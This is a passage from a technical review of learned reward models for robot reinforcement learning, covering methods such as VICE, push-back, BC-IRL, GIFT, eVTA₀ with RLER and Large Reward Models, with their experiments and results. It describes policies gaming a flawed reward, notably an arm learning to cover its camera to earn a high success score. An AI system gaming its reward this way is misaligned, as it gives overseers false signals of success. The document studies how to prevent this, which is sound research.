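The first update helps a lot, because most early attempts are misses, which the model scores correctly. But the update also makes covered cameras far more common, so the second update relies mainly on images that the model scores wrongly or that are about to become rare. Success then falls while the average score keeps rising.

Checking the reward model before training would probably not have revealed the error, because a sample of 20 early attempts has a 67% chance of including none with a covered camera. After one policy update, a sample of the same size almost certainly includes several. If someone then labels those attempts as failures, and the retrained reward model gives a covered camera a score of 0.1, the next policy update raises the success rate to over 99%.

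Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained their reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and they concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

### Corrections with and without new labels

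*SERL* also offers a method called VICE, which adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set as a failure and then retrains the classifier. It needs no new labels, and it would soon lower the score the classifier gives to images from a covered camera. However, it labels the policy's successes as failures too, and the original success examples only partly counteract this. If an image of a block in a bowl appears equally often under both labels, an optimal classifier gives it a score of 0.5.

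Ayalew and colleagues use a gentler correction, which they call push-back. For images from the policy's own attempts, they train the model towards 0.9 times its current estimate, so a score of 0.6 moves towards 0.54. They also keep training it on the expert videos so that expert behaviour still scores high.

The researchers tested this on six simulated arm tasks with five runs each. Push-back helped most on difficult tasks such as opening a door and using a hammer. On a simple reaching task, though, the policy's performance peaked about a tenth of the way through training and then fell, and it fell less without push-back. The researchers suspect the model was still lowering the scores of the policy's attempts after they had become good. All the policies were tested on the tasks they had trained on.

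Asking a person whether the policy has succeeded avoids the assumption that it always fails. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), the robot periodically asks whether an image shows success. It asks only tens of questions, which cover less than 0.1% of the images it collects, so the method combines the answers with VICE to use the rest of the data.

### Updating the reward through the policy it trains

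*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it will act more like the expert. Ordinary adversarial inverse reinforcement learning instead raises the reward wherever the expert went and lowers it wherever the policy went.

In each round, BC-IRL updates the policy with one PPO step on the current reward. It then compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states and calculates how a small change in the reward would have altered that PPO step. Suppose the expert moves at speed 1 and the updated policy moves at 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. If a slightly higher reward near the target would have produced a speed of 0.6, the error would have been 0.16, so BC-IRL raises the reward there. Zheng and colleagues used the same one-step derivative on Atari games, but BC-IRL's outer score is similarity to an expert.

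In a simple navigation task, four demonstrations approached a central goal from different sides, forming an X. The adversarial method's reward was high along the X and uniformly low elsewhere, while BC-IRL's rose smoothly towards the goal from every direction. When new policies started away from the X, those trained on BC-IRL's reward ended close to the goal, but those trained on the adversarial reward often did not. A policy trained three times as long on the adversarial reward did reach the goal, so that reward's main fault was a lack of guidance in new states.

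The researchers then used a simulated Fetch robot arm, which had to move its hand to within 10 centimetres of a target. They learned the reward from 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube 20 centimetres wide. For the test, they froze the reward, moved the targets into larger cubes and trained new policies from scratch. Both rewards depended only on the state, as in the method of Fu and colleagues.

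| Width of the test cube | New policy on BC-IRL's reward | New policy on the adversarial reward | BC-IRL's original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% |

The training cube fills only about 5% of the largest test cube, so most of those targets were new. This is one of the few experiments that test a learned reward separately from the policy trained with it. Reusing the reward worked better than reusing the policy, although it required more training. The 76% is an average over three runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The arm and its physics also stayed the same, and a designer could easily hand-write the reward for a reaching task.

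### Four kinds of reward in new scenes

*RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards in scenes with unfamiliar objects. Its method uses world models, networks that predict what the camera will show next. One predicts the effect of each robot action. Another takes an instruction such as "put the garlic on the plate" and generates images until it predicts that the task is finished. The last image becomes the goal, and the robot's reward rises as its camera view becomes more like it. The robot also gets a bonus when the first model predicts that the task is done.

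They compared this with three alternatives:

- a rule-based reward, calculated from exact object positions in the simulator
- an embedding-based reward, which reads a score from the world model's internal representation
- a proxy reward, in which a separate small network scores the images.

The last two learn to imitate the rule-based reward. On a successful attempt at picking and placing an object in a new scene, the rule-based and world-model rewards both gave sensible scores. The embedding-based reward did worse, and the proxy reward did worst. But this test used a single attempt, which succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the world-model reward would give a low score to a failure.

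The policy results are more extensive but harder to interpret. A large vision-based policy for picking and placing objects succeeded in 84.1% of attempts in new scenes after training in the world model, compared with 54.5% after training in the simulator on the rule-based reward. A rule based on object positions is still correct when the object changes, so the rule is unlikely to have caused the lower result. The policy trained in the world model had practised in many scenes, while the one trained in the simulator had practised in one. Much of the 30-point gap may therefore come from more varied practice, and little from the reward.

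### Mapping new objects to familiar ones

*GIFT* leaves the reward model unchanged and alters its input by matching new objects to training objects with the same role. A language model first compares demonstrations that a person prefers with ordinary ones, such as the shortest path, and describes what the person seems to want. If the person packs a paintbrush, the inferred intent might be "pack art supplies".

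When the robot later encounters modelling clay, the old reward scores it as if it were a paintbrush, while objects irrelevant to the intent count as distractors. The right match depends on the intent, since clay is equivalent to a paintbrush for packing art supplies but not for setting aside painting supplies.

In simulated tests with more than 50 objects, *GIFT* did better than matching by appearance or name, partly because those methods confused a paintbrush with a broomstick or a toothbrush. On a physical Franka arm, *GIFT* favoured packing the clay and storing a phone when the intent was to store valuables.

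The researchers also give a bound on the error from replacing a new state s′ with its match f(s′):

|R(s′) − R(f(s′))| ≤ L(1 − K)

K is the similarity between the two states, and L limits how quickly the reward can change as similarity falls. In the working system, K is either 0 or 1. When the language model judges two objects equivalent, the error bound is zero, which assumes that the judgement was right. The tests also did not include the feedback loop in the camera example, because *GIFT* ranked a limited set of trajectories and no policy trained long enough to find its mistakes.

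### A reward that predicts success

In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on the robot's own attempts, including the failures. Their model, eVTA₀, takes the instruction and the five most recent observations from two cameras and estimates the probability that the attempt will succeed. Training requires only a label for whether each attempt succeeded.

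Suppose half of the robot's approaches end in a firm grasp, from which it succeeds 80% of the time, and half end in a poor grasp, from which it succeeds 10% of the time. Before the grasp, the probability of success is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

The probability at each moment is therefore the average of the probabilities one step later, and the model's training targets are based on this relation. At the end of an attempt, the target is the label, 1 or 0. At every earlier step, the target is the estimate for the next step, taken from a slowly updated copy of the model. Training thus spreads information about the outcome backwards from the end of the attempt.

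A simpler alternative is to label every frame with the final outcome, which has the same average. But a firm grasp followed by an unlucky drop would then be labelled 0, and such noise makes learning harder. On a measure of how steadily the score rises during a successful demonstration, where 1 is perfect, the step-by-step method averaged 0.84 and the simpler one 0.37.

The robot's reward is the estimated probability minus 1. If the reward were the probability itself, a robot stuck where the estimate is 0.45 could keep earning 0.45 per step by doing nothing.

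Reward models trained on demonstrations tend to fail to detect when a task is going wrong. Robometer, which learns mainly from expert progress, scored 0.98 on demonstrations played forwards but 0.61 on the same demonstrations played backwards, when its progress estimate should fall. eVTA₀ scored 0.84 forwards and 0.77 backwards. In one failed attempt to put a bowl on a plate, eVTA₀'s estimate rose as the robot lifted the bowl and dropped as the placement became unstable, while Robometer's stayed high.

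Wu and colleagues first froze eVTA₀ and used it to train a general-purpose robot policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The policy's success rate rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points across the four groups of tasks. On the longest tasks it rose by 10.8 points, while training on the success label alone lowered it by 1.4 points and training on Robometer lowered it by 13.8. The policy practised for 6,400 episodes with each reward, but eVTA₀ had already learned from 1,600 labelled attempts, so it used more data in total than the success label alone.

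A frozen model's estimates of success probability can become inaccurate as the policy changes, because they describe the policy that collected the data. If that policy recovered from 10% of poor grasps and the current one recovers from 60%, the model still assigns a poor grasp a success probability of 0.1. This error occurs even in states that are well represented in the model's training data.

### A fixed and an evolving reward on a real arm

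RL with Evolving Rewards (RLER) deals with this by updating the reward between rounds of policy training. It was tested on a Franka arm with two tasks. In one, the arm picks a carrot off a moving conveyor and puts it on a plate. In the other, it picks up a shuttlecock, which is light and slips easily, and stacks it on another.

The starting policies had learned from 20 carrot demonstrations and 60 shuttlecock demonstrations, so only the reward was free of demonstrations. RLER then had two rounds:

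1. The starting policy made 50 attempts. The researchers trained eVTA₀ on them and used it to improve the policy.
2. The improved policy made another 50 attempts. The researchers updated eVTA₀ with these and improved the policy again.

For the fixed version, they pooled the same 100 attempts, trained eVTA₀ once, and trained the starting policy once on eVTA₀'s scores. Both versions had the same amount of data and the same training budgets for the reward and the policy.

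They tested each policy in 50 trials per task, some under the usual conditions and others out of distribution. In the out-of-distribution trials, they placed the carrot at a greater distance or in one of five rotations, and gave the shuttlecock a new colour or position.

| Policy | Carrot, usual | Carrot, new | Shuttlecock, usual | Shuttlecock, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 24/25 (96%) | 8/25 (32%) | 21/30 (70%) | 9/20 (45%) |
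| RLER, round 1 | 25/25 (100%) | 10/25 (40%) | 26/30 (87%) | 12/20 (60%) |
| RLER, round 2 | 25/25 (100%) | 17/25 (68%) | 27/30 (90%) | 16/20 (80%) |
| Fixed reward | 24/25 (96%) | 12/25 (48%) | 26/30 (87%) | 13/20 (65%) |

Under the usual conditions, the fixed and evolving rewards gave almost the same results. Under new conditions, the evolving reward (RLER) led by 20 points on the carrot and 15 on the shuttlecock. Most of this lead came from trials where the object was further away or in a new place. With a distant carrot, RLER succeeded in all five trials and the fixed version in one. With a moved shuttlecock, RLER succeeded in seven of ten trials and the fixed version in four. With the new colour, every policy succeeded in nine of ten.

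Over both tasks, RLER succeeded in 33 of the 45 trials under new conditions and the fixed version in 25. With so few trials, a gap at least this large would appear roughly one time in ten even if the two policies were equally good. Training is also partly random, and the results cover only one policy per method.

The two versions also differ in more than the reward. RLER's policy trained in two stages, starting the second from an already improved policy, while the fixed version's policy trained in one. Training in stages might help even if the reward never changed. A third version that kept the round 1 reward but otherwise repeated round 2 could test this.

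The experiment also doesn't test a reward frozen before any policy training. Half of the fixed model's data came from the improved policy, and a model frozen before training might have done worse without it. However, the policy learned from recorded attempts and couldn't immediately try whatever scored well. With only two rounds, it had little opportunity to find something like the covered camera. The experiment gives some evidence that updating helps under new conditions, but little evidence of how well it protects against an intensive search for errors in the reward.

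### Broad training, then no updates

Another approach is to train the reward model on data so varied that a policy rarely reaches situations unlike those in the data. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, adapted an existing vision-language model using 24 datasets: 20 from real robots, two of people handling objects and two from simulators. They labelled frames by their position in the video, much as Ayalew and colleagues did, and trained separate models to estimate progress, recognise completion and compare two frames.

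They then froze the models and used them to train a policy with PPO on simulated tasks from a benchmark outside the 24 collections.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% |
| Same vision-language model before adaptation, asked for progress | 54.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Adapted progress model | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The progress model gave about two thirds as much improvement as the simulator's exact reward. These differences are only a few points, and each figure comes from a single trained policy. Robometer helped here but had lowered success on the longest LIBERO tasks, so a frozen model's results in one setting are a poor guide to its results in another.

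The progress model was more accurate after the policy had changed. On attempts by the original policy, it gave a higher score to the better of two states, according to the simulator, 80.1% of the time. On attempts by the policy trained with the model's help, it did so 93.4% of the time.

This is the opposite of the camera example. The reward model had learned mostly from successful videos, and as the policy improved, its attempts came to resemble those videos. So a changing policy can move towards the reward model's training data as well as away from it. Clear successes may also be easier to judge than muddled failures. The policy trained for only about 768,000 simulator steps, so a longer run might still expose errors in the reward model.

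Wu, Yuan and colleagues also used the progress model on two physical robots. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them, and trained the policy to imitate the best ones. Success rose on every task, by between 12 and 80 percentage points, and rose most for pulling a tissue from a box, from 5 to 53 successes in 60. Scoring with the vision-language model before adaptation led to 57 successes on that task, but made the policy worse on two of the other tasks. Because the model scored each recording only once, the policy could not exploit the model's errors over repeated rounds.

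### How updating can damage a reward

A reward model updated along with one policy may stop being useful for training any other. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from comparisons while training a simulated running robot. They then froze each reward and used it to train new policies from scratch.

With the same number of comparisons, increasing the first policy's training during reward learning from 1 million to 8 million steps in total made that policy better but made the new policies worse. After long training, most of the comparisons were between two good runs, so the reward model had little information about how to get from falling over to running. A team that later retrained the robot with a different algorithm would find the reward much less useful than they would expect from the original policy's performance.

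Averaging several reward networks can help. In a small two-room world where the agent should stay in one room, single networks sometimes gave high rewards in the other room, which the first policy had rarely visited. Some new policies went there and earned almost nothing on the true reward. With an average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first one. The first policy scored about the same in both cases, so its score did not reveal the problem.

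Wu, Wang and colleagues didn't train a new policy on RLER's final reward, so it could have the same weakness. Keeping old examples in the training set, as Ayalew and colleagues do with their expert videos, should reduce forgetting. Even a carefully repaired reward may work only for a certain amount of training. After one of their repaired rewards failed in a longer run, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advised training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

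Updating the reward model also changes what a score means. In the grasping example, a firm grasp was at first worth 0.7 more than a poor one. Once the policy can recover from 60% of poor grasps, the gap shrinks to 0.2. Both estimates are correct, but the robot now gains much less from a firm grasp. If its recovery method then fails on a heavier object, it will have partly lost the habit of grasping firmly, which would have helped. The policy's critic also has to relearn its predictions after each update, as it does when the weights in a hand-written reward change.

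The worst case is a reward model trained on its own scores. If the arm's designers had used the model's scores to label new attempts, every attempt in which the arm covered the camera would have counted as a success, and retraining would have reinforced the error. More rounds would not have helped, because the labels would have added no new information about the task.

RLER avoids this by using a success label from outside the reward model for each of its 100 attempts per task. It weakens the label slightly, because it can give a failed attempt partial credit if the attempt resembles successful ones. The label also covers only the outcome, so a robot that crushed the carrot while moving it to the plate would still get a 1 unless the person or sensor supplying the label checked for damage. Using a vision-language model to supply the labels would save work, but the models used to judge videos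 of policies trained on generated reward code were least accurate on the best policies, which are the most likely to have found a flaw in their reward.
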